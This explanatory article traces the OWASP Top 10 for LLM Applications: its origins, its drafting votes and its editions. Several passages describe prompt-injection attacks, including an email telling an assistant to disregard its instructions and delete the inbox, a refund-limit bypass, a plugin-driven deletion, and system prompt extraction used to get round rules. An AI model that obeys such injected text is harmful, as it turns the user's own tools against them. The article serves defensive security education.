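# OWASP's volunteer community for large language model and generative AI security

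## OWASP, its Top 10 lists and the parts of an LLM application

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (the Project) is a volunteer effort that publishes free guidance on securing software built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is part of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit foundation for software security. The Project's best-known publication is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (the LLM list), a ranked list of ten risks that first appeared in August 2023. OWASP (2026) released the third edition in August 2026. How much readers can rely on such a list depends partly on what kind of document it is, and understanding that requires looking at an older OWASP list about websites.

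### The foundation and its projects

On September 24, 2001, Mark Curphey announced the "Open Web Application Security Project" (OWASP) on a mailing list and said its output would be open source. In the message, which OWASP keeps on its archived wiki, he asked for people with technical skills, translators, a graphic designer and somebody to run the website. OWASP dates its launch to December 1, 2001 and its incorporation as a US nonprofit to April 2004. It later changed "Web" in its name to "Worldwide".

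OWASP (2025) counted 5,220 members and more than 250 active projects, 62 of them started that year. The foundation's website also advertises over 100,000 "community members", a much looser count. Under OWASP's *Membership Policy* (2024), a member is a person or company that pays dues ($50 a year for most individuals) or holds a membership granted by the board, and taking part in a project does not make someone a member. Members elect the board, whose seven directors set the foundation's strategy, policies and budget (OWASP, *Global Board*).

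A project is a group of volunteers producing a tool, code or a document. Anybody may contribute without joining OWASP. Each project needs two to five leaders, who must be members. Under OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021), they serve as individuals and not on behalf of an employer. A project is not a legal entity and cannot open a bank account or sign a contract, so donations and agreements with companies go through the foundation. It must also publish under an open licence, so dissatisfied volunteers can copy the material and continue elsewhere. They could not keep using the name, according to OWASP's *Project Handbook*, which is still marked as a draft.

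The handbook sorts projects by maturity into incubator, lab and production levels. "Flagship" is a separate title for projects of strategic importance to the foundation, and both the web Top 10 and the Project hold it. Neither the title nor the policy requires foundation staff to check a document's technical claims before release, so the OWASP name is better evidence of the rules the volunteers worked under than of the document's accuracy.

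OWASP works in application security, which deals with flaws in software rather than in the network around it. Jeff Williams, who chaired OWASP from 2003 to 2012, started an application security practice in 1998, after a very large company told his employer that someone had to review every line of its code before it went on the internet. *User:Jeff Williams* describes the work as assessing applications, training developers and helping with security requirements and architecture. An assessment can involve reading the source code or penetration testing, which means attacking the running system from outside as an intruder would.

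### The original Top 10

Williams also traces the first list to government agencies that told him they knew application security was a problem but were "managing to" the SANS Top 20, which drew attention to network vulnerabilities. If agencies directed their effort by a list, application security needed one too. A small team at Aspect Security, the consultancy Williams had co-founded, led the drafting. CRN's *Group Names Top Web Application Flaws* reported that the list followed the SANS format and included broken access control, command injection and misconfigured servers. Williams acknowledges that taking part in OWASP helped Aspect by showing its skills and prompting customers to get in touch.

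Sources disagree on the year the web list first appeared. O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter from a book by Steve Wilson, who started the LLM list, gives 2001 as the year Williams wrote the web list, which is too early. Aspect Security opened in April 2002, and in *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, Williams (2003) posted the launch press release to a mailing list on January 12, 2003, for release the next morning. OWASP's *Top 10 2013* (2013) also gives 2003. The earlier date probably comes from confusing the start of the list with the start of OWASP itself, which dates from 2001.

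The web list is now in its eighth edition. Security firms and other donors supplied test results for more than 2.8 million applications, according to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). The team asked each donor how many applications it had tested in a given year and how many of them had a given kind of flaw at least once. An application with 4,000 instances of a flaw therefore counts the same as one with four. This matters because scanning tools log every instance, while human testers tend to write the flaw up once. The team classified flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. It analysed 589 of these weaknesses and grouped 248 of them into ten categories.

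The ranking combines prevalence with severity, meaning how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows. The team calculated severity by averaging scores attached to some 175,000 public vulnerability records. A more common problem can therefore rank below a less common one. On average, 3.80% of tested applications had a cryptographic failure and 3.73% had broken access control, but broken access control ranks first and cryptographic failures rank fourth.

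Test results from 2.8 million applications still miss some weaknesses, because they contain only what people already know how to test for. Years can pass between a researcher's discovery of a weakness and a reliable automated check for it. OWASP therefore uses the data to fill eight of the ten places and a survey of practitioners to fill the other two. The survey added logging and alerting failures, which are hard to detect from outside and which OWASP expects always to be underrepresented in the data. Respondents also voted overwhelmingly for software supply chain failures, in which an application is compromised through other people's components. That category has the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact. longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* puts the number of respondents at 221. That is a small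 sample for such a widely used document, but the survey only fills a known gap in the test data.

OWASP (2023) describes creating the first LLM list through a month of brainstorming, several rounds of voting and a public review. It does not mention any pooled test results.

### An awareness document and not a standard

A standard that someone can certify against consists of requirements that an assessor can mark as met or unmet. The web Top 10 instead lists categories of risk, many of which have no clear pass-or-fail test. OWASP calls it "primarily an awareness document" and, for anyone who uses it for coding or testing, "the bare minimum". No scanner can establish that a system has an insecure design, for example, and an assessor has to interview people and ask for records of past incidents to find out whether a company monitors its logs.

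For checking software, OWASP recommends its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) rather than the Top 10. It describes the ASVS as a basis for testing technical controls and a list of requirements for developers. OWASP tells makers of security tools to use only the ASVS, and discourages them from claiming that a product fully covers the Top 10, "because it's simply untrue". OWASP volunteers also developed CycloneDX, a format for listing the components in a piece of software, which the standards body Ecma International has ratified as ECMA-424.

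People have nevertheless treated the Top 10 as a standard since 2003, and its backers encouraged this from the start. The launch press release quoted Stephen Christey of MITRE, who welcomed the list as a way for buyers to hold vendors to a minimum set of expectations. OWASP's current page for the list does little to discourage treating it as a standard, since it opens by calling the list "the reference standard" for critical web risks and only then calls it an awareness document. The categories have also become broader, which makes them good for teaching but poor for auditing. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by the security consultancy NVISO, notes that the list once named vulnerabilities for immediate repair, whereas half of its categories now span more than 30 weaknesses each.

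The LLM list has the same form, with a description, examples and suggested mitigations for each of ten categories of risk. A team can use it to decide which risks to worry about, but a vendor's promise of "compliance" with it means very little.

### An email assistant, part by part

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model and uses its output. One example is an assistant that answers questions about a person's email and tidies the inbox.

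The model in the middle of the application only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text it is given, then the one after that, until it has produced a reply. It has no access to the mailbox. Ordinary software, written by the application's developer, handles everything else.

The developer has written a system prompt, which contains standing instructions to help the user manage email, keep answers short, and delete messages only on request. The user types a request, such as one for a summary of the week's mail from suppliers. The application then searches the mailbox and fetches the messages that seem relevant. These are the retrieved documents, which in other applications might come from company files or the open web. The application also has a tool, a function that deletes a message when given its number. (In 2023 people mostly called tools "plugins".) The model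 cannot run this function itself and can only produce a request to run it, as text in an agreed format.

When the user presses enter, the application joins the system prompt, a description of the tool, the user's request and the retrieved emails into one text and sends it to the model. If the model returns a summary, the application displays it. If the model returns a request to use the tool, the application deletes the message, adds the outcome to the text and calls the model again. An application that repeats this loop several times, with the model choosing the actions, is an agent.

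Suppose an attacker wrote one of those supplier emails and ended it with a line telling the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions and delete everything in the inbox. The line reaches the model in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions, so the model may well treat it as one of them and output a well-formed request to delete the mail. The application cannot determine whether the request originated with the user or the attacker, so it runs the function. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and did not have to break into any system. OWASP's 2023 edition describes nearly the same scenario, except that the hostile text is on a web page the user asks the model to summarise.

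This is prompt injection, which is input that makes a model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. Practitioners call it direct when the user types the hostile text and indirect when the text arrives inside retrieved material. The term's scope is not fully settled. For example, an early definition from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes malicious input created by a user, but in the email case the user is the victim.

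### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained instructions to do so. Willison chose the name because of the similarity to SQL injection, an old attack on databases.

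SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A carelessly written login page builds its command by inserting whatever the visitor typed as a username. If the visitor types `'; drop table users;`, the database receives a second command and deletes its table of users. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The command contains a placeholder, and the developer sends the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as a command.

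Willison hoped that model makers would offer something similar, with one slot for instructions and others for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. One OpenAI model already accepted an instruction and an input in separate fields, but attacks placed in the input field still worked.

The reason is that a database engine handles commands and values by different routes, which lets a developer keep them apart, while a language model has a single route for both. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, wrote in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark the untrusted passages, and model makers can train a model to favour the developer's text over anything that looks like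 an instruction elsewhere. Both measures lower the odds of a successful attack, but neither separates instructions from data inside the model. Filters for known phrases are less effective, since an attacker can reword a sentence indefinitely.

David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to limit what it can do once confused. His argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof. He says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection. Practitioners seem to share the worry, since prompt injection again ranked first in the 2026 edition of the LLM list, according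 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

David C takes a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who sends an email has no right to empty the recipient's inbox, so the email assistant should not have access to the delete tool while it reads strangers' mail. OWASP's 2023 edition suggests a milder measure, in which the application asks the user to approve each deletion. Ordinary code enforces both safeguards, so the wording of an email cannot override them. However, the same edition warns that a compromised model can hide or alter information on its way to the user. Approval therefore gives no protection if the confirmation box displays the model's own account of what it is about to do.

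### What developers could read in spring 2023

Very little of this existed in one place when work on the LLM list began. Wilson remembers a fairly large body of research on AI security in general but "very little organized research about LLMs". The general research covered topics such as poisoned training data and strings of characters that push a model towards a chosen wrong prediction. Much of it was of limited use to someone building an email assistant on a rented model. That developer has no say in the training data but does control which documents go into the prompt and what the delete tool may do, and there was little research on those questions.

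Early work on the security of AI systems was scattered and did not amount to settled advice. Preamble, a security company, privately warned OpenAI about prompt injection in May 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* refers readers to a December 2022 white paper from another firm, NCC Group. Academic work on indirect injection followed in early 2023. At OWASP, Rob van der Veer had been collecting notes on the security of all kinds of AI systems since 2022. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits, but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

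The references in the LLM list's first edition give a fair picture of the field at the time. As revised in October 2023, the entry on prompt injection links to four research papers, OpenAI's documentation and seven blog posts, three of them from the blog Embrace The Red. In its introduction to that edition, OWASP complained that developers had only "scattered resources" to go on, at a time when companies were rushing to put chatbots into their products. Wilson had spent the spring gathering those papers and posts.

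## Starting the list: from one draft to version 1.1 in 2023

### A draft written mostly by ChatGPT

Wilson came to the subject from product management rather than security research. He worked on Java at Sun Microsystems and later on cloud services, and by 2023 he was chief product officer of Contrast Security, which sells tools for finding flaws in applications. In an interview for the Curiouser & Curiouser podcast episode *Securing Agentic AI*, he said the list began with a marketing problem. Everyone at the upcoming RSA conference, a large security trade event, would want to talk about AI, and Contrast had to decide what to say. Once people knew he was interested, they began sending him articles on data poisoning and similar topics.

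He used ChatGPT to summarise the papers he had collected. Then, as he recounts in the O'Reilly book, he gave it a few examples from the web Top 10 and asked it to draft a Top 10 for LLMs in a similar format. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, he worked on this version, numbered 0.1, alone over one weekend. He sent it to Jeff Williams, then Contrast's chief technology officer and the author of the original list, without telling him that a machine had written most of it. He thought Williams could judge whether the list looked novel and worth pursuing. Williams said it was better than most first attempts at a Top 10 and that he should submit it to OWASP as a project.

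Wilson did not publicize ChatGPT's part at the time. In June 2023 he said on The Application Security Podcast's episode *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs* that he had done some research and written the list "just for fun". OWASP credits the first version to him alone in the project's readme file. Volunteers who joined that summer may not have known where the text they were revising came from. This probably did little practical harm, because they threw out half of the entries within five weeks and reworked the others.

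ReversingLabs listed the ten entries in the draft:

1. Prompt injections
2. Data leakage
3. Inadequate sandboxing (too little isolation between the model and other systems)
4. Unauthorized code execution
5. SSRF vulnerabilities (server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests for him)
6. Overreliance on LLM-generated content
7. Inadequate AI alignment (a model that pursues something other than what its developer wanted)
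8. Insufficient access controls
9. Improper error handling (error messages that give away confidential details)
10. Training data poisoning

Several of these are ordinary web risks in applications that use a language model, as one would expect from a draft modelled on the web Top 10. The draft also mixed causes with results. Code execution and SSRF are results an attacker can achieve through prompt injection, so a single attack could belong under three entries. The draft didn't cover plugins because OpenAI released its official plugin system while work on the list was under way.

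### Who signed up

Williams introduced Wilson to OWASP's board, and OWASP approved the project in May 2023. On May 16, OWASP (2023) created the project's repository on GitHub, a site where people edit files together. Wilson announced the project on LinkedIn late that month.

He had expected 10 or 15 people in the world to be interested. By the second week of work, 260 had joined the working group, and 170 had attended the first video call. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023) reported the 260 figure in June. OWASP counted over 370 members at version 0.5, over 440 at version 0.9 and nearly 500 at version 1.0.

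Those totals mostly measure interest. Joining meant signing up for a channel on Slack, a chat service, and Wilson told podcast listeners they were welcome to "just hang out and lurk". OWASP counted over 100 active contributors at version 0.5 and over 125 from version 0.9 onward. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!* (Paganini, 2023) gives over 130 for version 1.0, which is compatible with "over 125". OWASP does not explain how it defined "active". The credits in version 0.5 name about 60 people, and Infosecurity Magazine put the core team at 15.

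### Forty-three proposals, then ten

According to OWASP, members wrote up 43 distinct threats during the month of brainstorming, and the rounds of voting reduced these to ten. A sub-team then examined each of the ten, and OWASP opened the text to public review. Volunteers coordinated on Slack and a wiki, and at least some submitted proposals as files under their own names. For instance, a link left in version 0.5 leads to John Sotiropoulos's proposal on "insecure plugin integration".

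Infosecurity Magazine says over 45 vulnerabilities were "proposed in version 0.5", but 43 is the better figure because OWASP published it in the finished document. The magazine's number may be a rough count or include duplicates. Its wording is also slightly inaccurate, because version 0.5 contained ten entries and the other proposals were candidates for it.

The date of version 0.5 determines how long the volunteers had, and the evidence points to about July 1, 2023. The web address of OWASP's announcement contains the date May 4, 2023, which cannot be right because the repository did not exist until May 16. According to the announcement, the project started five weeks earlier, and Wilson dates that start to late May, which gives a date of about July 1. OWASP (2023) marked every entry in version 0.5 as first published on July 1, and Trend Micro, writing that August, described one draft in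 May and a second on July 1. A later Trend Micro page, *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, also wrongly dates version 0.5 to May.

The volunteers went from an open call to a list of ten entries chosen by vote in about five weeks. Wilson had told ReversingLabs that reaching consensus among more than 200 experts from different disciplines would be one of the biggest challenges. The debate over how to define a vulnerability surprised him most. Some of the draft's entries depended on human behaviour more than entries on OWASP lists usually do, and he found himself talking about AI safety as often as AI security.

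The group disagreed most about excessive agency, which means that an application lets its model do too much. Wilson recalled in August on The Application Security Podcast that some members thought it was not a security problem at all, while others thought it was the biggest one on the list (*Steve Wilson and Gavin Klondike -- OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*).

An example in version 0.5 makes a good case for including excessive agency, because it shows an ordinary design mistake that an engineer can find and fix. A customer service assistant can issue refunds, and its system prompt limits them to one month's subscription fee. A customer uses prompt injection to make the model refund 100 years of fees. The developer could have prevented this by enforcing the limit in the refund software, where a prompt could not change it.

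OWASP says it kept and improved half of the draft's entries. Four are easy to recognise in version 0.5: prompt injection, data leakage, overreliance and training data poisoning. The fifth is probably insufficient access controls, which resembles the new entry on permission issues. Code execution and SSRF no longer had their own entries. Listing them instead as possible consequences of insecure output handling, in which an application accepts the model's output without checking it, removed much of the confusion between causes and results.

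### From version 0.5 to version 1.0

OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on August 1. Seven of the ten entries kept their rank from a month earlier.

| Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1. Prompt Injection | Same name and rank |
| 2. Insecure Output Handling | 2. Insecure Output Handling | Same name and rank |
| 3. Training Data Poisoning | 3. Training Data Poisoning | Same name and rank |
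| 4. Denial of Service | 4. Model Denial of Service | More specific name |
| 5. Supply Chain | 5. Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | More specific name |
| 6. Permission Issues | 7. Insecure Plugin Design | Merger with Insecure Plugins |
| 7. Data Leakage | 6. Sensitive Information Disclosure | New name, up one place |
| 8. Excessive Agency | 8. Excessive Agency | Same name and rank |
| 9. Overreliance | 9. Overreliance | Same name and rank |
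| 10. Insecure Plugins | 7. Insecure Plugin Design | Merger with Permission Issues |
| (none) | 10. Model Theft | New entry |

The merger combined two related plugin problems. Under permission issues, the volunteers had described plugins that carry out a request without checking who originated it, so that text from one plugin can trigger an action in another. Under insecure plugins, they had described plugins that accept too broad a range of input. For example, a weather plugin that accepts a complete web address will fetch a page from an attacker's site if given that address. A developer securing a plugin has to deal with both problems, and the combined entry covers insecure inputs and weak access control.

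The merger made room for a risk that OWASP (2023) said had just missed version 0.5. This must be model theft, since it is the only entry in version 1.0 without a predecessor. It covers intruders who copy a model's files and customers who ask the model enough questions to train an imitation on its answers. Model theft matters most to companies that own a valuable model, and much less to someone building an email assistant on a rented one.

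Data leakage got its new name after some discussion. Gavin Klondike, a security consultant on the core team who specialises in attacking systems, said the final name describes the result shared by several failures. A model may repeat private text from its training data, pass on a document that the user has no right to see, or reveal a secret in its own instructions. "Leakage" fits the first of these better than the other two.

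OWASP did not explain the two longer names, but they seem meant to distinguish the entries from older problems. Ordinary denial of service floods a website with requests. With a language model, Klondike explained, an attacker can rapidly repeat a one-sentence request for a five-paragraph essay, which takes little effort to send but a lot of costly computing to answer. The supply chain entry covers models and training data from outside parties as well as the software packages that developers already knew to check.

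### What the sub-teams corrected

Version 0.9, a release candidate that OWASP issued in July as a final call for comments, already included the new names and the merger. By then each entry had a sub-team of at least 12 experts. The ten teams therefore had at least 120 places, close to the number of active contributors, although some people probably served on more than one team.

The sub-teams' work is clearest in the advice on prompt injection. In version 0.5, OWASP told developers to filter out malicious prompts by validating and sanitising input, much as they would for a web form. Version 0.9 replaced that recommendation with a note warning that no fully reliable defence exists inside the model and that developers have to put their controls outside it.

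This was a substantial correction. Wilson had expected that one of the experts, some of whom had worked on AI security for five years, would know a piece of code that solves the problem, but none of them did. The group did include people with direct knowledge of the attack, such as Kai Greshake, whose writing on indirect injection OWASP cites in the entry.

Some confusion remained in version 0.9, which defines insecure output handling as "a type of prompt injection vulnerability", although an application can mishandle output that no attacker has influenced. OWASP had fixed this by version 1.1, published on October 16. In that version, the entry covers failures to check a model's output before other software uses it, and OWASP distinguishes it from overreliance, in which people or systems trust the model's output too much.

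Ads Dawson, who worked at the AI company Cohere, led the work on version 1.1. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) reports that the team dealt with 35 suggestions from the community. They updated examples, tightened definitions and added the project's first diagram, which shows where each risk arises in a typical LLM application. The ten entries and their order stayed the same.

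### Publishing a flawed draft

OWASP called version 0.1 a "straw man", meaning a proposal put up for people to attack. It succeeded in getting experts to work, because it gave people who might have ignored an invitation to write a security guide something specific to disagree with. They seem to have felt free to disagree, since half the entries were dropped. It is harder to judge whether the draft also narrowed their thinking. Four of the final ten entries recognisably come from ChatGPT's list, but all four describe real problems that a group starting without a draft would probably have found anyway.

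People outside the group did not always treat the draft as unfinished. On May 29, *OWASP Top 10 LLM risks* (Divinsky, 2023) was already presenting it as a list of the ten most critical vulnerabilities. On July 12, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM* (Chopskie, 2023) introduced version 0.5 but then listed the ten entries of version 0.1. That same month, a US health department advisory cited version 0.5.

The numbering made this worse. OWASP had labelled the draft's entries in the same style as a finished list, so one label can refer to two different risks. DevSecOps Guides' *LLM* uses "LLM02:2023" for data leakage, but the second entry in version 1.0 is insecure output handling. It uses "LLM10:2023" for training data poisoning, but the tenth entry in version 1.0 is model theft. Two security teams could use the same label without noticing that they mean different risks. Anyone copying OWASP's method could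 easily avoid this by assigning permanent labels only to the final version.

### An eight-week timetable

Wilson planned the work in two-week stages with a fixed end date. He reasoned that companies were already rushing features to market, and that a project due the following year would describe technology that had since changed. In a later interview, he estimated that bodies such as MITRE or the US standards institute NIST would have needed a year or two, and he recalled his own plan as six weeks long. In June 2023, however, he had described an eight-week plan to both ReversingLabs and the podcast. Version 1.0 came out nine to ten weeks after the announcement.

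The example of plugins supports his argument for speed. They arrived after the first draft, researchers soon showed how to abuse them, and the volunteers had an entry ready within weeks. In one attack that Klondike described, hidden instructions on a web page got ChatGPT to delete a user's email through a plugin from the automation company Zapier. Zapier then added a confirmation button. A slower project would have missed the period when developers were making these mistakes for the first time. The drawback is that the volunteers built a whole category around one product feature that was only months old.

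The text shows signs of haste. In version 0.5, the entry on training data poisoning has a misspelled title and refers readers to "Inadequate Sandboxing", which was no longer on the list. The entries on excessive agency and insecure plugins have no references. The overview in version 1.1 still links to version 0.1's descriptions of four risks, including improper error handling. These faults were small, and later versions removed most of them, but they reached readers who were using the document to make decisions.

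### Ranking by judgment

The volunteers ranked the entries by opinion because there were almost no recorded incidents to count. Wilson recalled "a lot of spreadsheets and a lot of votings". In its account of the process, OWASP does not give vote totals or specify who could vote, so outsiders cannot tell how close the votes were.

The two leaders who explained the list's order gave different reasons for it. Wilson said prompt injection came first because it was the most exploitable problem at the time. Sotiropoulos, then a security architect at the software company Kainos, told Infosecurity Magazine that it came first because everyone faces it, whatever model they use and however they use it. He said insecure plugin design ranked lower because it affects only applications with plugins. Both tests are sensible, but Sotiropoulos's does not explain the whole list, because overreliance came ninth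 even though everyone who uses a language model is exposed to it.

The volunteers had some technical evidence. LangChain, a popular library for building LLM applications, had passed a model's output straight to a program that runs Python code. Anyone who could get the model to write a malicious command could run it on the server, and the flaw received an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In another case, a plugin could make a user's private code repositories public. Cases like these are a good reason to list an attack because they show that it works, but they provide very little information about how often it happens, and ranking attacks requires some idea of their frequency.

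Later review did not really test the order either. Each sub-team studied a single entry, and no one was specifically responsible for comparing entries. The near-identical rankings in versions 0.5 and 1.0 are therefore weak evidence that the first votes were right.

Even so, relying on judgment was reasonable in 2023. Even the web Top 10 uses a survey where test data lag behind, and nearly every risk in this field was new. Waiting for data would have meant publishing nothing while companies connected models to their customers' records. But the list looked more exact than it was, because numbering the entries from one to ten suggested that their order had been measured. Developers had good reason to check an application against all ten entries, but much less reason to rely on the ranking when deciding which to deal with first.

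The people who made the list expected its order to change. Klondike said in August 2023 that he would not be surprised if supply chain vulnerabilities rose to second or third place in the next version. Wilson told ReversingLabs that he wanted to include more data from real breaches, as other OWASP lists do, and to slow the updates to one every six to 12 months. The group planned to release version 2.0 in the first half of 2024.

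## Choosing the categories by vote: the 2025 edition

The group had aimed to release version 2.0 in the first half of 2024 but published it that November, as the 2025 edition. The process was longer and better documented than the one behind the first list. In the spring, OWASP had published a roadmap with dates for each step, from a vote on the existing entries in April to publication on October 1. The same announcement widened the group's charter to generative AI in general and introduced a core team of 16, with Dawson leading work on the list and Wilson leading the overall project.

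Anyone planning a similar list could follow the steps in this order:

| Step | Planned dates in 2024 | Who took part | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Practitioner survey | Before the roadmap | Anyone who chose to answer | More than 100 responses |
| 2. Vote on existing entries | April 15–30 | Newsletter readers and volunteers | Wilson shared results as slides in May |
| 3. Call for new entries | May 15–June 15 | Anyone, using a template | 34 candidates |
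| 4. Vote on candidates | June 16–30 | Any newsletter reader | Voters could create, update or ignore |
| 5. Merging | July 15–August 1 | Core team | 13 entries by September, then 12 |
| 6. Data analysis | August 1–September 1 | Data Collective | Did not decide the ranking |
| 7. Ranking vote | August 1–September 1 | Any newsletter reader | Up to ten choices from 12, closing October 15 |
| 8. Editing and layout | September 1–30 | Entry leads and core team | Release candidate by November 6 |
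| 9. Publication | October 1 | Core team | November 18 |

The schedule held until late summer. OWASP's September 2024 newsletter reported a slip of about four weeks, and on September 27 the project's wiki page, *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024), gave entry writers until October 4 to submit their text. The finished document came out seven weeks late, a reasonable delay for volunteers who had to run several votes and write ten entries.

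Turnout is the biggest gap in OWASP's account. The newsletter that reported the June vote links to the raw results and Wilson's summary slides on GitHub, but it describes the outcome only as trends and does not give the number of voters or explain how the team combined their answers. For the October vote, neither the newsletters nor the release announcement gives the turnout, vote totals or counting method. OWASP's November 2024 newsletter mentions "two rounds of community voting", although the roadmap had three. The April vote on existing entries was probably a survey, since OWASP thanked readers in its May 2024 newsletter for completing one about version 1.1.

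### What practitioners asked for

In the early 2024 survey, people gave their opinions of the current list and ranked areas to explore for the next one. Mello reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0* that about three quarters of the responses came from people who were new to the project or had only followed it until then. Many said their companies were interested in the project, and Wilson noted that many of these companies were AI security startups. Zimbres (2024) posted the data and a dashboard in *OWASP-Survey* that February.

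Respondents' main concern was data privacy. They also wanted advice on safety and bias, which surprised Wilson because application security teams had not dealt with these subjects before. Mello lists a third priority, mapping LLM risks to existing sources of vulnerability data, but this sounds more like the team's own aim than something respondents requested.

Privacy gained the most prominence in the 2025 edition. Sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth place to second, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. Wilson attributed the rise to "repeated incidents" in which applications had exposed private data, but gave no count. A separate candidate category for privacy violations did not make the list.

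The 2025 edition addressed safety less fully. In May the newsletter's editor, Krishna Sankar, had proposed that the new version cover the operator's security, the user's safety and the user's trust, and by July the newsletter was presenting this as the general focus. The entry on overreliance became one on misinformation, which shifts attention from the user's excessive trust to the model's false statements. Bias did not get its own entry.

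Seven of the ten entries in the 2025 edition (OWASP, 2024) have a section on related frameworks and taxonomies. These sections help readers who have to work with several lists at once, but they do not provide the mapping Wilson had wanted between the entries and records of real flaws.

### From 34 candidates to 12

To propose an entry, a volunteer filled in a template and uploaded it to a folder on GitHub. A proposal could be a new idea or a substantial rewrite of an existing entry. OWASP's June 2024 newsletter describes all 34 candidates. Three are rewrites of entries from 2023. Five concern people who use AI to attack others, for example with deepfakes or cloned voices, rather than flaws in an LLM application. Another candidate, improper error handling, had been in the draft that ChatGPT wrote, and the volunteers had already rejected it once.

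There were so many proposals that, at the meeting recorded as OWASP's *Episode 15* (2024), the team discussed expanding the list to a top 20 to recognise emerging vulnerabilities. It kept to ten, and the choice was later defended in the November newsletter with the slogan "a top list, not an everything list".

The June newsletter gave voters three options for each candidate, "Create/Update/Ignore". They could ask for a new entry, have the idea added to an existing one, or drop it. This scale is sensible because a risk can be serious without needing its own category. The newsletter invited every reader to vote and mentions no test of expertise. ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* likewise describes the project's discussions as open to anyone who wants to observe or contribute.

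OWASP's July 2024 newsletter reported that voters gave prompt injection very high priority, as expected. Agents had risen in importance, and so had attacks on system prompts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, also featured prominently.

The core team then had to turn these preferences into a shorter list. In July it replaced one of the project's regular open meetings with a meeting of its own members to work through the new threats, according to OWASP's description of the recording. By September, the team had reduced the ten existing entries and 34 candidates to 13 entries and was consolidating two of those. Most of the elimination therefore happened between the two public votes, when the core team decided how to use the June results.

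### Two candidates about system prompts

Two proposals from volunteers dealt with attackers obtaining an application's system prompt. Candidate C27, "System Prompt Leakage", covered disclosure of the prompt, which might contain sensitive information or help an attacker write better attacks. Candidate C06, "Bypassing System Instructions Using System Prompt Leakage", concentrated on the prompt's use in writing better attacks.

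Suppose the developer of the email assistant described earlier has put the mail server's password in the system prompt, along with the rule to delete messages only on request. An attacker who gets the model to repeat its instructions learns both the password and the exact wording of the rule, and can then write an email designed to get around that rule.

People on the project's Slack channel pointed out that these were two separate problems. Sankar concluded in the July newsletter that they should probably be added to existing entries. The leaked password would go under sensitive information disclosure, and the use of leaked instructions to manipulate the model under prompt injection. Insecure output handling could cover the failure to filter the instructions out of the reply.

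This was a good argument, but it did not prevail. By late September the wiki listed System Prompt Leakage as a single candidate with its own lead, Aditya Rana, and in November it took seventh place. OWASP said it included the entry because the community had strongly requested it and recent incidents had shown that developers could not assume their prompts would stay secret, but it did not respond to the point about overlap.

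The finished entry keeps both halves. OWASP's Japanese translation, *LLM07:2025 システムプロンプトの漏洩 (System Prompt Leakage)*, describes two attack scenarios. In one, an attacker takes login credentials from a prompt and uses them elsewhere. In the other, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids code execution, then uses prompt injection to bypass the ban. Both scenarios would fit under the older entries, as Sankar had suggested.

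The separate entry does have one practical advantage, which is that developers who mistakenly treat the prompt as a safe place for secrets and rules are more likely to notice a heading about system prompts than a paragraph inside a general entry on disclosure. Its guidance is that developers should never leave access checks to the model, whether through the system prompt or otherwise, because such checks have to be predictable and auditable. Wilson said in the November newsletter that overlap had never bothered him, because the document exists to get people thinking about risks and is not a "mutually exclusive taxonomy".

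That is reasonable for teaching, but it makes incidents hard to count, because the theft of the mail password could go under two headings and the totals depend on which one the counter picks. The name "System Prompt Leakage" also did not last. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists "Hidden context exposure" among the 2026 entries instead.

### Two candidates about agents

Among the proposals about agents, "Vulnerable Autonomous Agents" covered attacks on an agent's surroundings, internal state and logic. "Agent Autonomy Escalation", by Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, covered agents that gain more control than anyone intended through misconfiguration, an attack or unexpected interactions with other agents.

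Sotiropoulos, who led this part of the work, set out three options, which OWASP's August 2024 newsletter reproduced. The team could update the existing entries on excessive agency and insecure plugin design, merge them into one entry about agents, or update the first and replace the second with a new entry on multi-agent systems. Sotiropoulos was leaning towards the first option at the time.

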